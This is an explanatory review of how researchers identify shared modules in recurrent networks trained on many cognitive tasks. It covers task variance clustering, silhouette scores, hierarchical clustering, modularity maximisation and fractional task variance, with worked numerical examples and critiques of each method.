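# Identifying Shared Modules in Multi-Task Recurrent Networks and Measuring Their Overlap Across Tasks

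## What is a shared module in a network trained on many tasks?

A recurrent neural network is a set of artificial neurons whose activity at each moment depends on outside inputs and on their own activity a moment earlier. Neuroscientists use such networks as simplified models of brain circuits, and some now train a single network on many laboratory tasks, such as remembering a direction, comparing two stimuli or responding away from a target. A module is a part of the network that carries out one computation and that a researcher can separate from the rest. A module is shared when more than one task depends on it. In their review *How to study the neural mechanisms of multiple tasks*, Yang, Cole and Rajan (2019) asked whether overlapping populations of neurons support different tasks, how strong the overlap is, and what the overlapping part does.

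### The network

Much of this work uses the leaky recurrent network. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, write it as

$$\tau \frac{d\mathbf{h}}{dt} = -\mathbf{h} + \sigma\left(W_{rec}\mathbf{h} + W_{in}\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}_{in} + \boldsymbol{\xi}\right), \qquad \mathbf{z} = W_{out}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{out}$$

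Here **h** lists the activity of each of the N units, with N equal to 128 or 256 in the main networks. The term −**h** is the leak, which makes activity decay toward zero without any drive, at a rate set by the time constant τ. The recurrent weights $W_{rec}$ form an N × N matrix whose entry at row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The inputs **u** reach the units through the weights $W_{in}$. The bias $\mathbf{b}_{in}$ is a constant input to each unit, and **ξ** is random noise, independent for each unit. The activation function σ converts the total drive into an activity value. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), gives only positive values, while tanh gives values between −1 and 1. The simulation runs in discrete time steps, each of which keeps 80% of the old activity and adds 20% of the newly computed value.

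The output **z** is a linear readout, so each of its three components is a weighted sum of the units' activities plus a constant. One component signals whether the network is still holding fixation, as an animal would hold its gaze on a central point. The other two give the sine and cosine of the response direction.

The network has 20 inputs. One is a fixation input, which stays at 1 while the network should withhold its response. Four are stimulus inputs, which carry two directions, one in each of two "modalities" (comparable to colour and motion). Each pair of stimulus inputs encodes a direction θ with strength A as A sin θ and A cos θ. The remaining 15 are rule inputs, one for each task. The input for the current task is 1 and the other 14 are 0.

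With this coding, the rule input on any trial contributes one column of $W_{in}$, a fixed list of N numbers that acts exactly like an addition to the bias. In a 256-unit network, all 15 tasks therefore use the same 65,536 recurrent weights, and each task has only 256 input weights to itself. The rule inputs don't show which tasks are related, because every pair of rule vectors is equally different. Training interleaves the tasks at random and adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce the squared error between output and target. Driscoll and colleagues penalised high activity and strong weights but added no term that rewards modules.

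### One trial, two tasks

In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction as input, holds it in memory through a delay and then responds in that direction. The inputs change in steps, and each stretch of the trial with constant inputs (apart from noise) is called a task period.

| Task period | Duration (ms) | Fixation input | Stimulus input | What the trial demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
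| Context | 300–700 | 1 | off | Prepare; only the rule input identifies the task |
| Stimulus | 200–1,600 | 1 | direction θ | Take in the direction |
| Memory | 200–1,600 | 1 | off | Keep the direction |
| Response | 300–700 | 0 | off | Output the correct direction |

The context and memory periods have identical inputs, so the difference between a remembered 90° and a remembered 200° must lie in the activity **h**. A trial is correct if the fixation output does not drop early and the response is within π/10 radians (18°) of the target.

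MemoryAnti uses the same inputs except for the rule, but its target is θ + π, so the correct response to a stimulus at 90° is 270°. Both tasks require the network to take in, store and report a direction, and MemoryAnti also requires a reversal. The timing of the reversal determines which steps the two tasks can share. If it happens at the end, they can share the stimulus and memory steps. If it happens as the stimulus arrives, they can share the memory and response steps, because the memory then holds the direction of the coming response. Driscoll and colleagues found the early reversal in a network trained on just these two tasks. The network processed the stimulus period differently for each task, then used the same machinery for both.

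A written description of the tasks cannot determine how a trained network divides them into subtasks. Yang and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 2x + 1, which can be split into doubling x and then adding one, or into taking the square root y = √x and then computing 2y² + 1. They conclude that the right division of a task into subtasks depends on the mechanism of the system that performs it. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) instead starts from the description, and defines a task as a sequence of epochs, some of which recur in other tasks. This definition specifies what the tasks have in common, but not how a trained network handles the shared epochs.

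### The two task sets

Most results on shared modules come from two collections of tasks. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and co-workers introduced a set of 20 tasks, based mainly on experiments with animals. Driscoll and colleagues adapted it into a set of 15, with different task names.

| What the task demands | Names in the 20-task set | Names in the 15-task set |
|---|---|---|
| Respond toward a stimulus that stays on, after a go signal | Go | DelayPro |
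| Respond toward a stimulus that has disappeared | Dly Go | MemoryPro |
| Respond toward a stimulus at once | RT Go | ReactPro |
| Respond in the opposite direction, with the same three timings | Anti, Dly Anti, RT Anti | DelayAnti, MemoryAnti, ReactAnti |
| Choose the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli | DM 1, DM 2, Ctx DM 1, Ctx DM 2, MultSen DM | none |
| Choose the stronger of two successive stimuli | Dly DM 1, Dly DM 2, Ctx Dly DM 1, Ctx Dly DM 2, MultSen Dly DM | IntegrationModality1, IntegrationModality2, ContextIntModality1, ContextIntModality2, IntegrationMultimodal |
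| Respond to the second stimulus if its direction matches the first, or if it does not | DMS, DNMS | ReactMatch2Sample, ReactNonMatch2Sample |
| The same with categories (halves of the circle) | DMC, DNMC | ReactCategoryPro, ReactCategoryAnti |

"DM" stands for decision-making. The "Ctx" (context) tasks present both modalities and require the network to ignore one, while the "MultSen" (multisensory) tasks require it to combine them. "Dly" is easy to misread when comparing papers, because Dly Go corresponds to MemoryPro, not to DelayPro. Some pairs are not exact equivalents. For example, DNMS requires a response whenever the two directions differ, but ReactNonMatch2Sample requires one only when they are opposite.

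The five missing tasks were left out because the input code changed. The original network represents each modality with a ring of 32 input units, each tuned to its own direction, so two stimuli can appear as two separate bumps of activity. The simpler code replaces each ring with a single sine-and-cosine pair, in which two stimuli would merge into one. This reduced the inputs from 85 to 20 and made the network easier to analyse, but it ruled out every task with simultaneous stimuli in one modality.

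Later papers again change the task names or the set of tasks. In *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, Hazelden (2026) analyses a network trained on the 15 tasks but writes Pro for DelayPro, MemoryDecision1 for IntegrationModality1, and DMS for ReactMatch2Sample. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) train on 11 tasks from the 20-task family, so a finding about "the Yang tasks" may rest on about half of them.

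### State space, subspaces and fixed points

The state of a network with two units can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit's activity. During a trial, the state traces a path on this plane, which is called the state space. A network of 256 units has a state space of 256 dimensions, in which a state is still a point and a trial still traces a path.

A subspace is a set of directions in state space, such as a line through the origin of the plane, and it need not line up with any unit. Suppose that, measured from each unit's average, task A moves the state between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while task B moves it between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each unit swings between 1 and −1 in both tasks, so its task variance (the variance of its activity across the stimulus conditions of one task) is the same in both. The tasks therefore overlap completely when compared unit by unit, even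 though they occupy two perpendicular lines. Removing all activity along the line through (1, 1) eliminates the signal for task A and leaves task B unchanged, whereas silencing either unit halves each task's signal along its own line.

Both interventions are lesions. A lesion sets the output of chosen units, or the activity in a chosen subspace, to zero to find out which tasks the network then performs worse.

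A fixed point is a state at which the network stays if its inputs do not change. It is stable if nearby states flow into it. For example, two units that each excite themselves and inhibit the other can, with suitable weights, have one stable fixed point where unit 1 is high and unit 2 is low, another where the roles are reversed, and an unstable one in between, from which a slight push sends the state to one side. Such a pair can store which of two categories a stimulus belonged to. Storing a direction requires more fixed points, one for each direction. In a network of three units, these could form a ring in the three-dimensional space of the units' activity. An output that depends only on height is the same for every direction if the ring lies flat, but begins to vary with the stored direction when the ring tilts. Driscoll and colleagues found a change of this kind between the memory and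 response periods of MemoryPro.

Driscoll and colleagues call the ring in their network an approximate ring attractor, and they count points where the state moves very slowly as fixed points. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, re-analysed that network under memory-period inputs and found only two true fixed points on the loop, one stable and one unstable, with slow paths joining them. A remembered direction would eventually drift to the stable point, but slowly enough for the memory to survive a delay of 1.6 seconds.

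A network's fixed points also depend on its inputs. In a network trained on the 15 tasks, *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) reports a ring-like family of trajectories that retains the stimulus when the fixation input is near 1, and a collapse toward a single stable fixed point when it is 0. Driscoll and colleagues saw a ring at every step between the memory and response inputs in a network trained only on MemoryPro, so the same task can produce different structures in different networks.

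### Clustering and compositionality

Clustering and compositionality are easy to confuse. A network is clustered if tasks rely on distinct groups of units, and compositional if a process used in several tasks, such as memory, has a shared representation across them. When they introduced the 20-task set, Yang, Wang and their co-workers pointed out that a network can have either property, both or neither.

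A randomly connected network that mixes stimuli and rules in a high-dimensional space could solve many tasks without being clustered or compositional. A network that gave every task its own private population would be clustered but not compositional. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, for example, would have separate memories. In a network with both properties, one group of units would store directions for all the memory tasks and another would handle reversal for all the anti tasks. Linearly mixing that network's activity would preserve the shared representations but remove the groups. Similarly, in a two-unit network where each of two tasks uses only one unit, a 45° rotation would spread both tasks over both units.

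Clusters alone do not show that tasks share a module, and a network without clusters may still have shared modules. The 20-task networks with softplus units showed signs of both clustering and sharing. According to the summary in *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025), one subnetwork was active across tasks that require integrating evidence, and another was active while the network produced a response.

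### Four meanings of "the same module"

To specify exactly how much two tasks' modules overlap, we need to list the components that both tasks depend on and give their share of the total. Knowing that the tasks produce broadly similar activity does not identify these components. Which components count as shared depends on whether "the same module" refers to units, weights, subspaces or dynamics.

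In the classical sense, a shared module is a group of **units** that several tasks use. Yang and colleagues adopt this sense when they describe modules as groups of neurons and say that each task engages particular subsets of them. The total is the number of units, or of active units. The usual causal test is to lesion a group for the whole trial and compare the damage across tasks.

A shared module can be defined as a set of weights that several tasks use. Two tasks may need the same unit but different connections into it, so counting shared weights can give a different result from counting shared units. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) applies this definition to individual weights in a feedforward network with three hidden layers of 300 units, trained on five related calculations with binary sequences. The experimenters silenced weights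 one at a time, measured the effect on each calculation, and labelled each selected weight with the exact set of calculations it served, out of 31 possible sets. Weights in earlier layers tended to serve several tasks, while those in deeper layers tended to serve fewer. In a recurrent network, the same connection acts at every time step, so a single weight could serve the memory period of one task and the response period of another.

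A shared module can be a subspace of state space (a set of directions) that several tasks use. Saha and colleagues argue that a computation can be modular even when individual neurons are not specialised. They look for separable subspaces at three levels: among the units as they stand, after a rotation of state space, and after a more general linear transformation whose new axes need not be perpendicular. Each level includes the one before it, so a separation that exists among units also exists at the other two. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports that brains also use the same subspaces of neural activity to represent task-relevant information across multiple tasks.

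Two tasks can share a module in the sense that **the same dynamics**, or rules for how activity changes over time, carry out a computation in both. For instance, both might store a direction on the same ring. Driscoll and colleagues call such a recurring pattern a dynamical motif. Similar activity is not enough to establish that the dynamics are shared, as a two-variable example from Hazelden shows. In one linear network, each step multiplies x by a and y by b, and y has no effect on x. A second network is identical except that y also feeds into x with weight c. If both start with the same x and with y at zero, they follow exactly the same path. Their eigenvalues, which set the rates of decay, are also the same. But if y is changed by a small amount δ, this has no effect on x in the first network, while in the second, with a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 0.4, it shifts x by 0.4δ after one step and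 by 0.56δ after two.

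## How does clustering of unit activity find modules, and which choices decide the result?

If a module is a group of units, its members should take part in the same tasks. Researchers can find such groups by measuring how strongly each unit takes part in each task, then clustering units with similar profiles. Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced this method together with the 20-task set, and Driscoll and colleagues later adapted it to task periods. A clustering algorithm will divide any network into groups, even one that has no natural groups. How well the clusters represent modules therefore depends on what the researchers measured, how they scaled it and how many clusters they allowed.

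### Task variance

The procedure starts with a trained network whose weights no longer change and whose internal noise is switched off. The researchers run it through one task many times with different stimuli. In the decision-making tasks, for example, the directions cover the whole circle, and the difference in strength between the two stimuli ranges from very small to large. The task variance of unit i in task A is

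$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A) = \Big\langle \big[\, r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j',t)\rangle_{j'} \,\big]^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t}$$

where $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activity at time t in trial j, and angle brackets stand for averages. The inner average is the unit's mean activity at time t over all trials. The formula squares each trial's deviation from that mean, then averages the squares over trials and over time. It skips the fixation period, before any stimulus has appeared.

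Task variance measures how much a unit's activity depends on the stimulus, regardless of its total activity. For example, a unit with an activity of 1 when the stimulus is at 90° and 3 when it is at 270° has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. A unit that stays at 5 for both stimuli is more active but has a variance of 0.

The measure also doesn't depend on which stimuli a unit prefers. If one unit's activity follows 1 + cos θ and another's follows 1 + sin θ, where θ is the stimulus direction, both have a variance of 1/2 over a full circle. This makes the measure easy to apply to very different tasks and to recordings from animals. It also detects units that encode the response, because the correct response depends on the stimulus. But a unit that encodes only the rule, or only the time since the trial began, has zero variance in every task.

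### From variances to clusters

With 256 units and 20 tasks, the calculation gives 5,120 variances. Yang, Wang and their co-workers first dropped every unit whose variances summed to less than 0.001 across the 20 tasks, because they judged that such units mainly reflect noise. The exact threshold made little difference to their results. They then divided each remaining unit's variances by its largest variance, so every unit scored 1 in the task where it varied most. This turns each unit into a point in a 20-dimensional space, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each task.

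The k-means algorithm divides these points into k clusters, with each unit in exactly one cluster. It places k centres, assigns each unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its units, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

The algorithm needs k in advance. To choose it, the researchers compared distances within clusters with distances between them. If $d_{intra}$ is a unit's average distance to the other units in its own cluster, and $d_{inter}$ is its average distance to the units in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette score is

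$$s_i = 1 - \frac{d_{intra}}{d_{inter}}$$

provided that $d_{intra}$ is the smaller of the two. A score near 1 means that a unit sits close to its own group and far from the next one, while a score near 0 means that it could belong to either. The researchers ran k-means for every k from 2 to 30 and kept the k with the highest average score.

In the example network, they described the result as about 15 clusters, but their map of the same network is divided into 12. The gap is a first sign that the exact number carries little weight. The more informative result is which tasks shared a cluster:

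- One cluster varied mainly in the anti tasks.
- Two more served decision-making, one for each modality.
- Another varied both in the DM tasks and in the Dly DM tasks, where the network has to remember the strength of the first stimulus. This parametric working memory and ordinary perceptual decisions thus appeared to use the same units.

The pattern recurred in independently trained networks with the same settings, and lesioning the clusters tested their causal role. Connections varied among units within a cluster because units tuned to different directions need different input and output weights, even when they serve the same tasks.

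### Four units and three tasks

A small invented example shows what each step keeps and discards.

| Unit | Variance in tasks 1, 2, 3 | Sum | After dividing by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 1, 0 |
| b | 0.04, 0.04, 0 | 0.08 | 1, 1, 0 |
| c | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| d | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 |

All four units pass the threshold of 0.001. After normalisation, a and b are identical, although their variances differ a hundredfold. Variance grows with the square of activity, so the fluctuations in a's activity are ten times as large as those in b's. Absolute size matters only at the threshold. A unit with variances of 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0 would have the same normalised profile as a and b, but the threshold would exclude it.

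Without normalisation, the best division into two clusters puts a on its own and groups b with c and d, because all three have small variances compared with a. Units b and c would then share a cluster despite having no task in common. With normalised variances, the best division is {a, b} and {c, d}.

Normalisation hides how much a unit contributes, but the raw variances wouldn't reliably show this either. If b's outgoing weights were ten times those of a, the two units would pass on equally large signals.

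Unit d is hard to assign because it varies equally in tasks 1 and 3, so it resembles a and b in one respect and c in another. With two clusters, the silhouette scores of a, b, c and d are 1, 1, 0.42 and 0.29, which average 0.68. With three clusters, {a, b}, {c} and {d}, units a and b still score 1, but c and d score 0 under the usual convention for units that are alone in a cluster. The average falls to 0.5, so the rule selects two clusters. This hides the only unit that links tasks 1 and 3 by grouping it with c, which is not involved in task 1.

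### Variance in each task period

Averaging over a whole trial can make two tasks look more alike than they are. For example, a unit's activity might vary only during the stimulus period in task A and only during the response period in task B. If these two periods are equally long and make up the whole trial, and the variance is 1 in each active period, the unit has a task variance of 0.5 in both tasks. It looks fully shared, even though its activity varies at different stages of the two tasks.

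Yang, Wang and co-workers therefore also computed variances for separate stretches of the trial, and found a cluster that was highly selective in the response period but not the stimulus period. Driscoll and colleagues based their method on this finer division. They reasoned that each change of input gives the network new dynamics, so a single task period is the natural place to look for a single computation.

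The result is a variance matrix with one column for each unit and one row for each period of each task. The researchers divided each column by its largest entry. Without the context period, in which variance was low, the definitions of the 15 tasks give 49 periods. The network they analysed in most detail had 128 units, so its matrix would have 49 rows and 128 columns.

They grouped the columns with Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. It starts with every unit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between units and their cluster centres, until one cluster is left. In the four-unit example, a and b merge first, adding 0 to this total, then c and d, adding 0.5, and finally the two pairs, adding 2.25. A tree diagram, or dendrogram, records the merges, and cutting it at a chosen height yields a set of clusters.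 They applied the same method to the rows to group task periods that engage similar units.

They preferred hierarchical clustering to k-means because the groups seemed to be nested. The first split in the tree separated stimulus computations from response computations, and later splits separated finer variants, such as pro and anti stimulus periods.

The sorted matrix showed blocks in which a group of units had high variance for a group of related task periods. The researchers labelled the unit clusters a to z and numbered the task-period clusters.

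| Task periods | Task-period cluster | Units with high variance |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate responses to a new stimulus | 2 | A group separate from cluster c |
| Stimulus periods | 4 and 5 | Clusters k to o |
| Memory of a category | 6 | Clusters t and u |
| Delayed responses based on memory | 9 | Cluster c |
| Memory of a direction or strength | 10 | Clusters a and b |
| ReactMatch2Sample, ReactNonMatch2Sample, ReactAnti | 1, 3 and 8 | One task in each cluster |

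The split between delayed and immediate responses makes sense because the network can prepare the direction of a delayed response in advance and then only has to produce it, whereas an immediate response requires it to process new stimulus information while responding.

Clusters 1, 3 and 8 each contain periods from a single task. Driscoll and colleagues infer that the computation in these periods is so distinct that other tasks are unlikely to reuse its dynamics. The clustering alone supports only the weaker conclusion that these periods engage distinct combinations of units. The individual units may still be shared with other periods. Suppose one period engages units 1 and 2, another engages units 3 and 4, and a third engages units 2 and 3. The third is equally far from the other two and may cluster with neither, yet each of its units is also active in one of them.

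### The comparison across networks

Unit 17 in one network has no counterpart in another, so researchers cannot compare two variance matrices column by column. Driscoll and colleagues instead compared the relations between rows, which represent task periods. For each network, they put the rows in a fixed order, taken from one reference network, and computed the correlation between every pair. Each correlation measures how similarly the network treats two task periods. With 49 periods, each network has 1,176 distinct correlations, which they then correlated between networks.

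The analysis covered 48 combinations of settings, such as the network architecture, activation function and initial weights, with three networks for each combination. Trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled untrained ones. The block structure therefore came from learning the tasks, not from the inputs or network design alone. The set of task periods that did not cluster with any others also stayed similar across settings.

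This is strong evidence that different networks arrive at similar relations between task periods, but weaker evidence about clusters of units. The row correlations also agreed in networks with tanh units, where the variance matrix is not sparse and the groups do not correspond to single units. Saha and colleagues likewise found distinct unit groups with softplus but not with tanh. A high correlation between two networks is therefore compatible with one having sharply separated unit groups and the other having thoroughly mixed units.

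### How many clusters?

In both studies, the researchers used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters from a range they had set. Yang, Wang and their co-workers allowed 2 to 30 clusters, and the chosen numbers spanned that whole range across 256 networks with different settings. A result of 30 may mean that the best number was above the limit.

A result of two clusters is even harder to interpret. The silhouette score compares a unit's own cluster with the nearest other one, so it is undefined for a single cluster, and the procedure cannot detect an absence of clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh or rectified tanh units had the minimum result of two, so they may have had two groups of units or none. Driscoll and colleagues searched from 3 to 40 clusters, so their version would have divided the units of these same networks into at least three. Counts from the two studies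 are not directly comparable at either end of the range.

The score also tends to be biased towards a few large clusters when clusters are only weakly separated. *Recurrent Temporal Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Unsupervised Encoders for Biomechanical Movement Sequences* (2026) gives an example from short windows of movement data, which merge into one another because they come from continuous trajectories. The score fell from 0.247 with 2 clusters to 0.142 with 20 and was nearly flat from 7 upwards, so it did not single out the 10 clusters that the study used. If unit profiles also vary gradually, a small optimal k may reflect this bias as much as the network's organisation.

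Researchers can also choose the number of clusters by criteria other than the silhouette score. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) used Ward's method to group 22 tasks performed by language models, based on the activity of the models' attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). The silhouette score peaked clearly at 2 clusters, but the paper reported 5 because this was the finest division that stayed the same across all nine models. Stability across models is a sensible criterion for describing what networks have in common, whereas the silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are.

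The choice of tasks also affects the clusters, because every row of the variance matrix counts equally in the distance between two units. Under the task definitions, the five decision-making tasks in the 15-task set have five periods each and supply 25 of the 49 rows, while ReactAnti supplies one. Two units that differ only in ReactAnti are therefore at most 1 apart, while two that differ completely in the decision-making periods are 5 apart. As a result, the method can make much finer distinctions in specialisation for decision-making than in specialisation for ReactAnti. Adding near-duplicates of a task would make the clusters related to it more distinct, even if the network's activity on the original task stayed the same.

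### Where to cut the tree

Driscoll and colleagues used the silhouette score to decide where to cut the dendrogram, but they call the resulting threshold arbitrary. When they lesioned the units for category memory, they combined clusters t and u, and for continuous memory they combined a and b. Each pair lay on the same branch of the dendrogram. They give no numerical rule for when to merge neighbouring clusters, and they present this as a limitation of linking unit clusters to dynamical motifs.

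Merging two neighbouring clusters matters little for a general picture of the network but a great deal for exact overlap, as the four-unit example shows. If the cut falls between the first and second merges, the clusters are {a, b}, {c} and {d}, and tasks 1 and 3 share only {d}, which contains 25% of the units. If the cut falls above the second merge, c and d form one cluster with an average profile of (0.5, 0, 1). Tasks 1 and 3 now appear to share this cluster, so the overlap doubles to 50%, although the network's activity and weights have not changed.

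The tree contains more information than any single cut. A cluster that appears only at the chosen height depends heavily on that choice, so someone claiming that two tasks share a module could check whether the claim holds over a range of heights. Clusters that persist from a low cut to a high one are well separated from their neighbours. The letters a to z suggest 26 clusters for 128 units, or about five units each, so moving two or three units across a boundary could change a cluster considerably.

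### Variance shows involvement, not need

A unit's activity may vary during a task without helping the network perform it. For example, if two units always have the same activity and connect to the same targets, one with a weight of +1 and the other with −1, their signals cancel out even if both units have high variance. Similarly, in a task where the network should ignore one modality, a unit that still responds to the ignored stimulus has positive task variance, even if later stages discard its signal.

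Driscoll and colleagues argue that variance is a sign of use because their training penalised activity, so any departure from zero probably benefited some task. They set the penalty at 10⁻⁶, the highest level at which the networks still performed every task with more than 80% accuracy. The penalty makes useless activity less likely but does not rule it out. Because the tasks share recurrent weights, a unit that is essential in one task could be driven in another as a side effect, if the weight changes needed to suppress it there would impair performance elsewhere. The argument applies even less well to the original 20-task networks, because the basic training objective of Yang, Wang and their co-workers penalised only output error.

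The procedure can also make the opposite mistake and discard a unit that a task needs, because a necessary unit's activity may not vary with the stimulus. For example, a unit might have a constant activity of 1.5 throughout a context task, which inhibits the units that respond to the irrelevant modality, and no activity in any other task. Its task variance is 0 in every task, so the procedure removes it as inactive, even though silencing it could ruin performance on the context task. A map of task variance therefore leaves out units that carry little besides the rule, and these are the units that might switch modules on and off.

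Even when a unit is useful in two tasks, equal variances don't show that it does the same thing in both. For example, 1 + cos θ and 1 + cos 2θ both have a variance of 1/2 over a full circle. A unit whose activity follows the first in task A and the second in task B responds differently to 0° and 180° in task A but identically in task B. Its normalised profile is (1, 1), the same as that of a unit with the same tuning in both tasks. A cluster shared between two tasks is thus a group of units that carry some stimulus information in both. To learn which information, and whether the network needs it, researchers have to examine tuning and the effects of lesions.

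### Are the boundaries between clusters real?

Clustering assigns each unit to exactly one group, but the profiles of real units might vary continuously. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, examined whether the boundaries between such groups correspond to differences in how a network works. Their networks had 100 recurrent units and learned one or two simple tasks. In the perceptual decision task, the network had to judge which of two noisy inputs had the higher mean. In the go/no-go task, it had to briefly remember which of two signals it had received.

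Tanner and colleagues grouped units by the correlation of their activity over time, which can give very different results from grouping by task variance. For example, units that follow 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ have the same task variance, so grouping by variance would put them in the same cluster. Their activities have a correlation of −1, so grouping by correlation tends to separate them.

The method, modularity maximisation, treats the correlation between units i and j as the strength of a link, $A_{ij}$. It subtracts the strength $P_{ij}$ expected by chance in a comparable network and looks for the division into modules that maximises

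$$Q = \sum_{ij} (A_{ij} - P_{ij})\,\delta(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the module of unit i, and δ is 1 if both units are in the same module and 0 otherwise. Q is large when the links within modules are stronger than expected.

In an example network trained on the perceptual decision task, the method found four modules. Two were tied to the start and end of the fixation signal. The other two tracked the running difference between the inputs, one rising when the first input was ahead and the other when the second was. When the researchers cut the connections from the module favoring the first input to the output, accuracy fell to almost zero on trials where that input was the correct answer, but did not fall on the other trials. Cutting the connections from the module favoring the second input had the opposite effect. The boundary between these two modules therefore separated units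 that supported different answers within one task, not modules that different tasks might share.

The other tests concerned connections and dynamics:

- **Input weights.** Tanner and colleagues grouped recurrent units by the similarity of their incoming weights from the input units. Applied to the activity correlations, this grouping gave a Q of 0.33, well above the values for randomly shuffled labels.
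- **Local sensitivity.** The Jacobian is a matrix whose row i shows how unit i's next activity would respond to a small change in each unit's present activity. Units with similar rows tended to have correlated activity. Along the paths that the network followed during trials, the average correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.40 for the perceptual decision task and 0.27 for the go/no-go task, over 50 networks each.
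- **Single lesions.** The researchers silenced each unit in turn and measured how the network's next step changed from 625 starting states. Units with correlated activity had similar effects when silenced. The correlation between these two similarities was 0.59 in a go/no-go network and 0.26 in a perceptual decision network.

These results show that the boundaries carry information about wiring and function, but not that there are gaps between the groups, because units without gaps can also pass the comparison with shuffled labels. For example, units spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1 have no natural boundary. If the similarity of two units is 1 minus the distance between them, cutting the line in the middle gives an average similarity of about 0.83 within the halves and 0.50 between them. Assigning the labels at random gives about 0.67 in both cases. A stricter test would compare the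 real network with artificial units drawn from a smooth distribution with the same overall correlations.

Tanner and colleagues' results suggest that units within a module differ considerably. They replaced each unit's activity with its module's average and compared the result with the original. The average correlation was 0.71 in the perceptual decision task and 0.69 in the go/no-go task. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to roughly half of the variance, so the module averages missed about half of what the units did. The researchers call the modules "nearly decomposable", Herbert Simon's term for parts of a complex system that are largely but not completely independent. They also doubt that "modular or not" is a well-posed question, since the same network may behave modularly only in some situations.

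Module boundaries can also change with the task. When Tanner and colleagues trained one network on a perceptual decision task and a go/no-go task, they could tell which task it was performing just from how its units divided into modules. A unit could therefore be grouped with different units in each task. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues report that units in networks trained on tasks with common subtasks form functional clusters, but these clusters can depend on the current input and need not match groups of strongly connected units.

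This is less of a problem for clusters based on task variance, because each unit's profile already covers all the tasks and its membership is fixed by construction. But the fixed label can hide changes in which units group together from task to task. In *Discrete boundaries between neural populations in recurrent neural networks* (2024), a short conference version of their study, Tanner and colleagues stress that their method produces discrete populations by design and that the open question is whether those populations matter to the network. Their networks were much simpler than the 15- and 20-task networks. They did not run these tests on the clusters found by Yang, Wang and their co-workers or by Driscoll and colleagues, so their work does not show whether those clusters have gaps between them or are convenient divisions of a continuum.

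## How many units or weights do two tasks share?

Researchers can compare two tasks by checking whether both use each unit or weight, without first sorting the network into clusters. This gives either a graded score for each component or a count of the shared ones, and both depend on how the researchers define "use".

### Fractional task variance

Yang, Wang and their co-workers introduced a graded score for units, fractional task variance (FTV). It compares a unit's task variance (TV) in two tasks:

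$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A) - \mathrm{TV}_i(B)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(A) + \mathrm{TV}_i(B)}$$

A unit that varies only in task A has an FTV of +1, one that varies only in task B has an FTV of −1, and one that varies equally in both has an FTV of 0. An FTV of 0.5 means that the variance in A is three times that in B, and 0.8 means nine times.

In the earlier four-unit example, the FTV between tasks 1 and 3 is +1 for a and b, −1 for c and 0 for d. FTV therefore identifies d as the shared unit, which the division into two clusters did not show. Like normalisation, FTV gives a and b the same score.

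For each pair of tasks, Yang, Wang and their co-workers calculated FTV for every unit active in at least one of the two, then plotted the distribution. The 20 tasks give 190 pairs, and they informally sorted the distributions into five typical shapes, which were similar across independently trained networks.

| Shape | Task pair | Distribution of FTV | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Anti and DM 1 | Peaks at both ends, few units between | Mostly separate units |
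| Inclusive | Dly DM 1 and DM 1 | Strongly skewed towards Dly DM 1 | No unit serves DM 1 alone |
| Mixed | DM 1 and Ctx DM 1 | One broad peak around 0 | Overlapping units, used to differing degrees |
| Disjoint-equal | Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 | Peaks at both ends and at 0 | A private group for each task and a shared group |
| Disjoint-mixed | DMC and DNMC | Many units at the ends, the rest spread between | Private units plus unevenly shared ones |

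Counting the shared units requires cut-offs. For the two Ctx DM tasks, the researchers used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 1. They assigned units above 0.9 to one task, units below 0.1 to the other, and units between 0.4 and 0.6 to the shared group. On the usual scale, these cut-offs are 0.8, −0.8 and the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Units with scores between these ranges belong to no group, so the three groups do not cover the whole network.

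An inclusive shape can also have two explanations. Task B may use only a subset of task A's units, which would produce a peak at +1 from A's private units and other values from the shared ones. Or the two tasks may use exactly the same units with the same tuning, but with activity three times as large in A. Every unit then has nine times the variance in A and an FTV of 0.8, so the distribution is strongly skewed even though neither task has private units.

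*Decoding the Enigma* (2023) applies the same histograms to networks trained on working-memory tasks and interprets a single central peak as a sign that most units are equally active in both tasks. Strictly, the peak shows only that the activity of most units depends equally strongly on the stimulus in both tasks.

The shapes also depend on the activation function. In gated recurrent networks with tanh units, Yang, Wang and colleagues typically found a single narrow peak, even for task pairs that were disjoint with softplus. Saha and colleagues recomputed FTV for Anti and DM 1 in their 11-task networks, using only the variance at the last moment of the stimulus. With softplus, |FTV| was 0.74 and 74% of units exceeded 0.5, their cut-off for a specialised unit, compared with 0.39 and 30% with tanh. A unit just above this cut-off still has about a third as much variance in its less preferred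 task as in its preferred one.

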